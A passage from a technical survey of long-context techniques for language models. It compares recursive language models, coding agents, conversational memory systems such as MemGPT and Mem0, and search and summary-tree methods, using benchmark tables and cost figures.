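Moving the text out of the window accounts for most of the improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, and it doesn't require a recursive language model. When Zhang and colleagues put the text in a file, OpenCode's score rose from 18.0 to 64.0 on CodeQA and from 0.0 to 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly ahead of the recursive language model on both. The recursive language model led OpenCode by four points, or two questions, on OOLONG. The difference was large only on OOLONG-Pairs.

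One reason may be that the recursive language model can return its answer from a variable, while a coding agent normally writes its reply itself. An answer in OOLONG-Pairs can contain thousands of pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

### Reading the reported gains

According to the paper's abstract, recursive language models beat compaction by 26 percent, CodeAct with sub-calls by 130 percent and Claude Code by 13 percent. These figures match the median relative gains over the four benchmarks, calculated from the scores in the table. Compared with Claude Code, the recursive language model scored the same on CodeQA, 8.7 percent higher on BrowseComp-Plus, 16.7 percent higher on OOLONG and almost nine times as high on OOLONG-Pairs. The median gain is 12.7 percent, halfway between the two middle values. In points, the gains were 0, 7.3, 8.0 and 51.5, in the same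 order.

Claude Code also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, so that comparison mixes the effects of the harness and the model. OpenCode ran on GPT-5 and is the fairer comparison. The same calculation against OpenCode with the text in a file gives a median gain of about 2 percent, a figure that isn't in the abstract.

The paper also reports a 28.4 percent gain over GPT-5 alone on OOLONG. This matches a score of 56.5, which *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) quotes from an earlier version of the paper. With the revised score of 56.0, the gain is 27.3 percent, or 12 points, which is about six of the 50 questions.

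### When search is enough and when sub-calls are needed

Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-calls to find out what they contribute. The model could still write code to inspect the text, but it had to do all the reading itself, through the shortened output.

| Version | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

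On the first two benchmarks, sub-calls added three or four points. The answers in these benchmarks depend on a few files or documents, so code can find the right place and the model can read it directly.

In one BrowseComp-Plus run, GPT-5 answered a question from 1,000 documents, 8.3 million tokens in total, while reading little of the text. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and asked who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a town festival named after the stew. GPT-5 first wrote a program to search for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant". It had guessed from the description that the stew was Filipino, so the program also searched for "dinengdeng", "bagoong" and "La Union", which don't appear in the question. The search led to an article in one of the documents, and a sub-call on that document returned the winner's name,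 Maria Dalmacio. Two more sub-calls confirmed it.

The run cost $0.079. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost about $2, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate for texts of this size. The search was this quick partly because GPT-5 knew something about Filipino food. A model searching a company's private archive couldn't guess project names this way, so it would have to start with the words in the question.

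On OOLONG, code without sub-calls scored 36.0, eight points below GPT-5 with the whole text in its window. With sub-calls, the score rose to 56.0. Labelling thousands of questions requires reading them, but code alone has to rely on keywords. A rule that looks for "stand for" will catch many questions about abbreviations, but "What is the capital of Peru?" and "What is the population of Peru?" start with the same words and belong to different categories.

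On OOLONG-Pairs, code without sub-calls raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 43.9, and sub-calls added another 14.1 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from code, including its ability to build a long list of pairs.

Prime Intellect's tests with GPT-5-mini also separate these effects, because OOLONG comes in several versions. In one version the text includes the category of every entry, which leaves only the counting. There the model made no sub-calls, counted with pattern matching, and got perfect scores at every length. When the categories were missing, the recursive language model did worse than GPT-5-mini alone, and telling it to rely more on sub-calls lowered the score further. On transcripts of real Dungeons & Dragons sessions, the recursive language model did much better than GPT-5-mini alone and got some answers right at around 300,000 to 400,000 tokens. Neither system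 succeeded beyond that. Prime Intellect used 50 questions for each version.

The result without categories conflicts with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found a clear gain on the same kind of data. They used a stronger root model and a single length of 131,000 tokens, and either could explain the difference. GPT-5-mini may also have split the work badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the root model's first attempt at dividing a task strongly affects the result, and that including example runs in the instructions improved it, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks.

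Sub-calls help less when the partial answers are hard to combine. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) compares a recursive language model on GPT-5 with a group of agents that share notes in ordinary language. The recursive language model did better on OOLONG, where code can add up the results. It did worse on questions about several documents. The paper attributes this partly to having a single root model reconcile every partial answer.

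A sub-call can also be a complete agent with its own files and tools, started by the code, as in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026). On 199 OOLONG questions with texts of up to four million tokens, this raised the score of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 71.75 to 81.36 percent, with GPT-5 as the model in both cases. These scores are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because the question sets differ.

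### What it costs

A recursive language model controls how many sub-calls it makes, so its cost varies much more than that of a single call. The table gives the average cost per question in dollars, followed by the standard deviation.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.13 ± 0.07 | – | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Compaction agent | 1.31 ± 1.46 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
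| Claude Code (Opus 4.1), text in file | 1.25 ± 0.54 | 2.03 ± 1.49 | 0.98 ± 0.55 | 2.99 ± 1.16 |
| Code only | 0.18 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.42 | 0.69 ± 1.16 |
| Code and sub-calls | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the cost as comparable to that of other methods. The recursive language model cost less than Claude Code on every benchmark, but about three times as much as GPT-5 alone on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. Some of the other cost figures depend on the choice of model. The recursive language model made its sub-calls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the compaction agent wrote its summaries with the still cheaper GPT-5-nano.

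On OOLONG the standard deviation of the cost is twice the average. Since a cost can't fall below zero, most runs must have cost less than $0.43 and a few several times as much. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, and that a few long runs, in which the model struggled to find an answer, raised the average.

The algorithm does not limit the number of sub-calls. GPT-5 typically made about ten for an OOLONG question, but Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands, one for every line of the text. Zhang and colleagues added a warning about cost to Qwen3-Coder's instructions and left better safeguards to future work. Someone running such a system would want to set a spending limit per question.

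It is also slow, because in Zhang and colleagues' version each sub-call waits for the previous one to finish. In the Qwen3-Coder run above, eight batches took 77 seconds, but would have taken about ten if run at the same time. Prime Intellect's version lets code send a batch of sub-calls in parallel, but GPT-5-mini did not always use this. The recursive language model took considerably longer than a single call in all the company's tests.

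The labels from the worked example also disappear once the model answers the question, because the REPL starts fresh for each question. If the next question is about the same list, the model has to repeat the labelling.

### What deeper recursion adds in theory

So far each sub-call has been an ordinary model call, which Zhang and colleagues call depth one. At depth two, a sub-call can be a recursive language model with its own REPL and sub-calls, and each further depth adds another level. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study how much a model gains from such nesting.

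Yang and colleagues' formal model has only two operations, call and return. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the subproblem. A return closes the new context and adds its answer, without the reasoning behind it, to the paused one. The contexts form a stack, and the language model can read only the one on top. Yang and colleagues ask which problems this system can solve if the input has length $n$ and no single context may exceed a length $S(n)$, which must be at least $n$.

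In the table, $\mathsf{TIME}(f)$ is the set of problems a computer can solve in about $f$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(f)$ is the set it can solve with about $f$ cells of memory and no limit on time.

| Nesting | Problems the model can solve with contexts of length $S$ |
|---|---|
| None | At least $\mathsf{TIME}(S)$, at most about $\mathsf{TIME}(S^2)$ |
| A fixed number of levels | $\mathsf{SPACE}(S)$ |
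| Unlimited | $\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S)})$ |

Without nesting, everything the model writes stays in its context, so it runs out of room after about $S$ steps. A model that summarises its work and clears the context can reuse the same space indefinitely, which gives it the power of a computer with $S$ cells of memory. Yang and colleagues prove that no way of managing a single context does better.

A fixed number of levels adds nothing to this in theory, where constant factors are ignored. With three levels, for instance, at most three contexts exist at any moment, and together they hold up to $3S$ tokens. In practice, a threefold difference in memory can matter, and a model might find it easier to split a problem into calls than to write a good summary.

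With unlimited nesting, the stack can hold exponentially many paused contexts, so the total memory can be vastly larger than the context window. Yang and colleagues show how to simulate a long computation with such a stack. To find out what a memory cell contains after step $t$, the model calls itself to find the relevant contents after step $t-1$, and those calls do the same for step $t-2$. Each context needs only the input and two numbers, the step and the position of the cell. For a computation of a trillion steps, each number takes about 40 binary digits. However, the stack may be a trillion levels deep, and the model repeats a great many calls unless the system saves earlier answers.

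These results are about long reasoning and have little bearing on long texts, because they require $S(n)$ to be at least $n$, which means the input already fits in the context. Yang and colleagues point out that when an answer is hidden in a long text, the difficulty is accessing the text, which recursion alone doesn't solve.

They also count Zhang and colleagues' system among the shallow ones that are no more powerful than summarisation. That is true in their model, where each call's storage, including the workspace of the program around it, stays within the limit. But a recursive language model's REPL can hold variables much longer than any context. In the worked example, the list of labels grows with the text, and code can look up any label. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a summary of limited length can't do that. So for texts that exceed the window, a single level of sub-calls with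 a REPL can do things that summarisation can't.

Yang and colleagues also tested reasoning. They trained a small model to evaluate positions in Go on a 4×4 board by calling itself on each position that could follow. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, it reproduced the complete search 38.5 percent of the time. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning in one context reached 1.0 percent, and one that could also erase and summarise reached 5.6 percent. On positions like those in training, the recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in its context, while the model that only wrote out its reasoning needed up to 16,356.

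Zhang and colleagues tested depths of up to three with GPT-5. On OOLONG-Pairs, with only 20 questions, the score rose from 58.0 at depth one to 65.5 at depth two and 76.0 at depth three. The score changed by two points or less on BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG, and on CodeQA it rose to 66.0 and then fell to 58.0. Depth three is still a fixed depth, so the theory doesn't predict the gain on OOLONG-Pairs. The gain may come from sub-calls that can check and correct their labels with their own code. Wang tested depth two with two other models, and it did no better than depth one on any test and usually did worse.

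## Remembering long conversations

Unlike a novel, a conversation keeps growing while people ask questions about it. An assistant that talks with someone for a year has to decide after each message what to store, so the objection to summarising before the question is known applies to every message.

Facts also change as people move house and switch jobs, and nothing in an old message shows that it is out of date. Dates matter more in conversations than in most documents, but people seldom spell them out. In one LoCoMo conversation, Melanie mentions in May 2023 that she painted a lake sunrise last year. A system asked when she painted it should answer 2022, but it can't work that out if it stored her sentence without the date of the message. Replies such as "yes, the second one" can't be understood without the message before them.

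### MemGPT's tiers

Charles Packer and colleagues designed MemGPT in 2023, when GPT-4 had a context window of 8,000 tokens. They copied an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs can use more data than the fast memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window takes the place of the fast memory, and the model moves much of the text itself by calling functions.

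| Part | Location | Contents | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | In the window | Rules and a list of functions | Nothing |
| Working context | In the window | Key facts about the user | The model's calls |
| Message queue | In the window | Recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front | The harness |
| Recall storage | Outside | Every message | The harness adds to it, and the model searches it |
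| Archival storage | Outside | Longer notes and documents | The model writes to it and searches it |

Suppose the working context contains the line "works at Aster" and the user writes that she now works at Birch. The model calls a function that replaces the line. When the window is nearly full, the harness adds a warning to the model's input so the model can save anything important. If the window still fills up, the harness removes the oldest messages and updates the summary to include them. The complete messages stay in recall storage. When the user later asks about her previous job, the model can search that storage, read the results one page at a time, and reply once it has the answer.

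All of this depends on the model's judgement. If the model doesn't record the new job, the outdated line stays in its window and influences every later reply. MemGPT's open-source successor, Letta, keeps the basic design. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal agent that edits a core memory in the window and uses vector search on an archive outside it.

### Extracted facts, linked notes and raw messages

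Mem0 treats writing to memory as a separate job:

1. A model reads the new messages and writes down short facts.
2. The program finds the stored facts that are most similar to each new one.
3. The model adds the new fact, uses it to update an old one, deletes an old one, or does nothing.
4. When a question arrives, vector search returns the closest facts, and the model answers from those.

Mem0 compresses conversations heavily. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) used it to reduce histories of about 101,600 tokens to about 2,900 tokens of facts each. For each question, the model received 20 facts, or about 1,000 tokens. Writing the facts to memory is slow. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) measured more than 1,000 model calls and about two hours of processing for one history of similar length.

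A-Mem stores notes instead of bare facts. A model gives each note keywords and a short description of its context, then links it to related notes. It may also revise older notes when a new one is added. Search returns the most similar notes and the notes linked to them, which works only if the right link exists. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) gives the example of a question that connects Nate's video game tournaments with something Caroline did. The two events share only the month of July, so no link joins them, and following links from the tournament notes leads to more about Nate but nothing about Caroline. An agent that reads the first results can notice the month and search for it.

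Links between messages can help a system find evidence without improving its answers. Sun (2026), in *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering*, linked the original LoCoMo messages by the names they mention and their order in time. With 25 messages returned per question, the share of the evidence found rose from 79.7 to 84.5 percent. The answer score, which counts words shared with the reference answer, went from 42.1 to 42.6, which could be due to chance. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and a stronger one might have made more use of the extra evidence.

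MemMachine stores the original messages. Staff at MemVerge, the company that makes it, wrote *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and so have a commercial interest in the results. A conventional program splits each message into sentences and indexes each one for vector search. When a sentence matches a question, the system fetches the whole message, the one before it and the two after it, because a message that names a restaurant, for example, may not include the reason for the recommendation. A second model ranks these groups, and the answering model reads the highest-ranked ones in chronological order. MemMachine also has a model write a profile of the user's preferences, but it takes specific facts from the original messages.

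Wang and colleagues report 91.7 percent on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini and 93.0 percent on LongMemEval, another set of questions about past chats, with GPT-5-mini. On LongMemEval, returning more results added 4.2 points, laying them out better added 2.0, and indexing sentences instead of whole messages added 0.8. The changes to searching and reading helped more than the change to storage.

### A change of job, stored two ways

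The job change shows what each kind of storage puts at risk. Suppose the user sends two messages months apart:

- 1 May: "My new job at Aster starts next week."
- 14 August: "Last day today! I start at Birch on the 24th."

Suppose a user tells an assistant in May that she works at Aster, tells it in August that she works at Birch, and asks it questions in September. A system that extracts facts stores "works at Aster" in May. In August the model writes "works at Birch", the program finds the older fact, and the model has to choose what to do with it. A system that keeps the raw messages doesn't have to make that choice in August, but it has to find the right messages in September.

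| What the answering model receives | Where do I work now? | Where did I work in June? | When did I start at Birch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fact, updated: "works at Birch" | Birch | Unknown, or wrongly Birch | Unknown |
| Two extracted facts, because the model added the new one and kept the old | Aster or Birch | Aster or Birch | Unknown |
| Both messages with their dates | Birch | Aster | 24 August |
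| Only the May message | Aster | Aster | Unknown |

Mem0's third step is meant to make updates like the one in the first row. This update gives the right answer to the most likely question but erases the information needed to answer the second. A more careful extraction, such as "at Aster from May, at Birch from 24 August", would answer all three, provided the model keeps the dates.

Raw storage loses nothing, but a search can easily miss the August message because it doesn't contain "job", "work" or "Aster". A lexical search for "job" finds only the May message, which leads to a confident but outdated answer. An agent that suspects a change could search for "start" or "last day". A model with the whole history in its context window would see both messages without searching.

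Some systems keep both organized notes and the original messages. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains ordinary text documents sorted by topic, and each statement in them has a date and a link to the messages it came from. For example, the agent records a job change as one paragraph with two dated events. Removing the topic documents lowered accuracy on the LoCoMo benchmark, and removing the original messages lowered it more.

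### What goes wrong in writing and updating

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the system failed to store, update or find a fact. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps separately. It contains 403 short conversations in which a user states facts, corrects them, asks the assistant to forget them or hints at a preference. Some conversations combine several such events, and the system has to reconstruct their order. The researchers scattered each conversation through unrelated chats, producing histories that average about 61,000 tokens, and added passages that resemble the relevant facts without changing them.

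The table gives the percentage of correct answers about updated facts and about sequences of changes. It also shows how often the answer used an outdated value, and how often it revealed something the user had asked the system to forget. GPT-4.1-mini gave the answers in the first three rows. The retrieval rows use lexical search on the original messages.

| System | Updated facts | Sequences of changes | Outdated value used | Forgotten value revealed |
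|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 82.5 | 72.7 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
| Retrieval of whole sessions | 82.1 | 78.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| Retrieval of single messages | 51.9 | 44.4 | 13.6 | 19.5 |
| Mem0 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| MemOS | 80.2 | 72.9 | 5.2 | 22.0 |

Mem0 got about half of the questions on updated facts wrong, but it gave an outdated value only about a tenth of the time. Hao and colleagues attribute most of its errors to missing detail. Mem0 usually found the right session, but the short facts it stored left out the order of events and the surrounding information.

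Retrieving single messages in their original words did no better than retrieving Mem0's facts. A correction such as "no, make that the 14th" is useless unless the system also returns the message it corrects. Whole sessions supply that context, but they also give the model far more text to process. MemOS, which stores long passages close to the original dialogue, did nearly as well as retrieving whole sessions. MemOS comes from the same company as most of the study's researchers.

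Forgetting is harder for systems that keep everything. With the full history in its window, GPT-4.1-mini revealed a quarter of the things it should have forgotten, compared with 13.5 percent for Mem0. Some of Mem0's advantage may reflect how little it stores, since it answered only 64.5 percent of questions about plainly stated facts. Goel and colleagues note that Letta's agent can edit its core memory when a user asks it to forget something, but can't delete anything from the archive or the message history.

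### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most claims about conversational memory are based on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *Harness the Memory* (2026) examined 52 papers on memory systems and found that these two made up 62 percent of the benchmark tests.

The LoCoMo benchmark contains ten two-person conversations that models generated and human annotators checked. The conversations average 588 messages over about 27 sessions, according to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025). Most researchers use 1,540 of its questions. About 55 percent of these can be answered from one message, 18 percent require several messages, 21 percent are about time, and 6 percent require inferring something that neither speaker said.

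The other 446 questions are adversarial and have no answer in the conversation. Many researchers leave them out. Kyrkewood explains that a system gets full marks on them for replying that it has no information, so a system that has lost most of the conversation does well.

LongMemEval's usual version has 500 questions, each with its own history of 39 to 66 chat sessions between a user and an assistant, about 115,000 tokens in all. Chroma's comparison of full and shortened chat histories used questions from this set. The numbers of each type are:

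| Question type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 70 |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 56 |
| A preference the user expressed | 30 |
| Several sessions combined | 133 |
| Dates and durations | 133 |
| A fact that changed | 78 |

Thirty of the 500 have no answer in the history, and the model should say so.

Published counts of a LoCoMo conversation's length range from about 10,000 to 26,000 tokens, depending on the counting method. Even at 26,000 tokens, a conversation fills only about a tenth of a 256,000-token window, and LongMemEval's histories also fit in such a window. When MemGPT appeared, a model with an 8,000-token window needed external memory to answer questions about conversations this long. A current model can read the whole conversation, so a high LoCoMo score doesn't show that a system can handle text longer than a model's context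 window. A system that scores below the full-context baseline has given up accuracy to read fewer tokens.

Good recall on LoCoMo also doesn't guarantee that a system can act on what it remembers. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores fell to between 40 and 60 percent on MemoryArena, where later steps of a task depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

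### Memory systems against the full history

Goel and colleagues, of the research institute Mila and Mozilla, compared several memory systems in one harness, including their own prototype, MilaMem, which keeps messages as written and marks those that a later message has replaced. HippoRAG 2 extracts facts into a graph but uses them only to find whole sessions of the original text. The full-history system puts the most recent messages in the window, up to a fixed number of tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna answered the questions with its reasoning switched off. The BEAM benchmark has questions about very long conversations, here up to a million tokens. STALE tests whether a system recognises outdated information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

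| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, one million tokens | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| Full history | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 | 69.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

On LoCoMo, the full history beat every memory system, and Mem0 trailed it by 12.6 points. On LongMemEval the order reversed, with Mem0 20 points ahead. In the million-token column, the full-history prompts averaged only 122,000 tokens, so the model saw roughly the last eighth of each conversation, and the results don't show how a million-token window would perform. Each system ran once with one set of options, and Goel and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking of the top systems. HippoRAG 2, which returns original text, scored at least as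 high as Mem0 on all four tests.

Other researchers got very different results for the full history on LongMemEval. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used GPT-5-mini, Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, and *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table compares their scores with those of Goel and colleagues.

| Answering model | LoCoMo, full history | LoCoMo, Mem0 | LongMemEval, full history | LongMemEval, Mem0 |
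|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.9 | 57.7 | 82.4 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | – | 66.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.8 | 81.2 | 51.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2 | 80.3 | – | – |

The full history scores higher in every comparison here except one. *User as Code* (2026) also reports 85.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash with the full LongMemEval history, so the 51.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna is unusually low. Luna's reasoning was switched off, which may have contributed, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, the next lowest, also ran without reasoning. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit left GPT-5-mini at its default settings.

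Mem0's scores vary just as much. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 73.6 percent on LoCoMo in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which describes a rival system, lists 92.5 percent for Mem0, a figure from Mem0's own research. None of the four independent results is above 81.2 percent. A-Mem scored lower but more consistently, with 58.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 60.1 percent with GPT-6 Luna.

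Some of the variation comes from the model that writes the facts. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, had different models write Mem0's store and then answer from it, using 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 percent when it answered from facts it had written itself, the same as with the full history, but 84 percent when it used facts written by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Upgrading an assistant's model therefore doesn't repair the facts an older model wrote, unless the system has kept the original messages and can extract the facts again.

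A low-compute search of the raw messages is also a strong baseline. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with vector search over the original messages, using a small open model to answer. On LongMemEval, the search scored 78.0 percent, the best memory system 64.0, Mem0 57.0 and A-Mem 47.4. With an older embedding model, the same search scored 63.2, just below the best memory system, so a weak baseline would have reversed the conclusion. In a further comparison, every system used the same search method and the same amount of text. Raw messages then answered 88.9 percent of the 72 questions on changed facts correctly, against 79.2 percent for the best memory system, a lead of seven questions. Extracting and updating facts should help most on these questions.

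The remaining argument for extraction is cost. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that, for a history of 100,000 tokens, Mem0 becomes cheaper than resending the history after about ten questions, even with the discount that providers give for repeated input. In Peng's test, Mem0 became cheaper after between 372 and 596 questions. Peng's conversation was much shorter, which makes resending it cheap. Peng also used the same model to extract the facts and answer the questions, whereas Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a cheaper model for extraction.

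### Lexical search, vector search and the harness

A system that keeps the raw messages still needs a way to search them. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents either lexical or vector search on 116 LongMemEval questions. They tested ten combinations of five models and four harnesses. The harnesses were their own Chronos and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harness either put the search results directly into the model's context window or wrote them to a file that the model had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

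| Model and harness | Vector, in window | Lexical, in window | Vector, in file | Lexical, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
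| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

When the search results went into the context window, lexical search won all ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. LongMemEval's answers are often exact strings, such as dates or names, which suits lexical search. Sen and colleagues don't claim that it would also win on material where the evidence is rarely literal, such as scientific abstracts.

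The harness mattered about as much as the search method. With lexical search, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 108 questions correctly in Chronos (93.1 percent) and 89 in Claude Code (76.7 percent). GPT-5.4 in Codex answered 44 fewer questions correctly when results were sent to files, falling from 93.1 to 55.2 percent, although the search itself was the same. The model had to open the file, find the relevant part and continue, and it often failed at one of these steps. With files, vector search was ahead in five of the ten pairs.

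Even in the lexical condition, Chronos gives the model the 15 best results of a vector search before the agent's first search. It also adjusts its instructions to the type of question. In every harness, the searched files contained both the raw chat and dated events that a program had extracted from it. The dated events help with questions about time, which would otherwise require the model to work out dates from phrases like "last year".

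A second experiment varied the number of unrelated sessions, from a history of five sessions up to the full 39 to 66. Accuracy did not fall steadily as sessions were added, for either kind of search. At full length, the results should have matched those of the first experiment for search in the window, but they didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0 percent with lexical search, up from 76.7, and vector search was ahead in five of the nine pairs that Sen and colleagues tested with both kinds of search. They don't explain the difference. The 17-point change between two runs of the same combination is larger than most of the gaps between lexical and vector search in the table, so the experiment is better evidence that the harness matters than that lexical search is more accurate.

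## Does a prepared structure beat searching the original text?

Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026) argue in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* that an agent needs a document's structure as well as a search tool. In their example, a search of Walmart's 170-page annual report for "operating income" finds one figure for the whole company and another for its US business. The agent can tell them apart from the section headings but not from the matching lines. An outline, summary tree or graph shows the agent where each passage belongs, and can also lead it to a section whose wording it would not have guessed.

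The opposing view is that a capable agent can do this for itself. It can read the lines above a match to find the heading, then search again with better terms. An index takes effort to build and can lose details, such as the date missing from the summary of Caroline's support group.

MemWalker's tree outperformed vector search, but the paper did not compare it with an agent that searches repeatedly. Three experiments come closer to testing whether a prepared structure beats searching the original text, because each compares several methods on the same documents with the same base model. In all three, the researchers' own system won.

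### A flat list of summaries or a tree

*VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary tree for PDF files. Its authors work at the drug company Roche, where a clinical study report can approach a thousand pages. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the document as page images, one page at a time. When the topic changes, it closes the current span of pages and writes a title and summary for it. It then groups neighbouring spans into broader topics. In a second pass it rewrites each summary using the neighbouring summaries, because two spans covering different doses may both be summarised as "liver function test results".

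VistaTree can use its summaries in two ways. In flat selection, it has all the lowest-level summaries in view at once, like ReadAgent. In stepwise navigation, it works down from the broadest topics, like MemWalker. Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,091 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 2,325 from LongDocURL, whose documents run up to 149 pages. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | MMLongBench-Doc, score | Tokens per question | LongDocURL, score | Tokens per question |
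|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat selection | 43.5 | 24,018 | 43.2 | 31,992 |
| Stepwise navigation | 42.1 | 25,842 | 38.5 | 29,334 |

The flat list did better than stepwise navigation on both sets. Stepwise navigation saved 8 percent of the tokens on one set and used 8 percent more on the other, because the extra steps cancelled out the savings from a shorter starting list. ReadAgent's flat list also did better than a rebuilt MemWalker. Navigation is still necessary when the list of summaries is too long for the window, but the list fitted even for the longest document here, which had 468 pages.

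Vector search scored 40.4 on LongDocURL, 2.8 points below the flat list and 1.9 above stepwise navigation. The comparison isn't quite fair because vector search used extracted text while VistaTree read page images, and 44.5 percent of the evidence in LongDocURL is in tables, figures or page layout. Cheng and colleagues did not test an agent that searches repeatedly without an outline.

The results suggest why a summary list might help. In a sample of 30 documents, vector search that returned 26,000 tokens of passages per question reached 99.5 percent of the pages that held the evidence, but only 3.5 percent of the passages came from those pages. The same model scored 58.1 when given only the right pages. An index may therefore help more by keeping other text out of the context window than by finding the evidence.

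### Plotlines as search terms

A novel has no headings to show what each part is about. In *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026), a model divides each chapter into scenes and describes each one. It then writes the book's main storylines and splits them into narrower ones, forming a tree four levels deep with about 50 entries.

The model first receives the tree and the 20 scenes that vector search ranks closest to the question. It then either answers or picks a storyline, whose title becomes the next search query. This can repeat for up to ten rounds. The tree therefore supplies search terms, and the model reads the scenes in their original wording.

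Ou and Lapata also ran the same loop without the tree, so the model had to write its own queries. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly. The books average between 88,000 and 187,000 tokens.

| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order with notes (MemAgent's method) | 27.4 | 40.1 | 52.7 |
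| Tree of Agents | 32.7 | 45.7 | 58.3 |
| One vector search, 20 scenes | 31.4 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| Repeated search, model's own queries | 33.4 | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Repeated search with the storyline tree | 35.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |

In Tree of Agents, each agent reads one chunk, the agents exchange findings and read further chunks, and then they vote. The low scores for reading in order probably understate how well it can work, because Ou and Lapata appear to have run it on Qwen3 without MemAgent's training. That training made a very large difference in earlier tests.

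The last two rows are the most direct test of a prepared structure. The tree gave 15 more correct answers out of 596 on DetectiveQA, 22 more out of 2,177 on NovelQA and 178 more out of 2,872 on LiteraryQA. Ou and Lapata tested significance only against the strongest method that reads the text without searching it. Their 95 percent intervals for those comparisons are about ±4 points on DetectiveQA and ±2 points on the other sets. If similar margins apply here, only the gain on LiteraryQA is clear.

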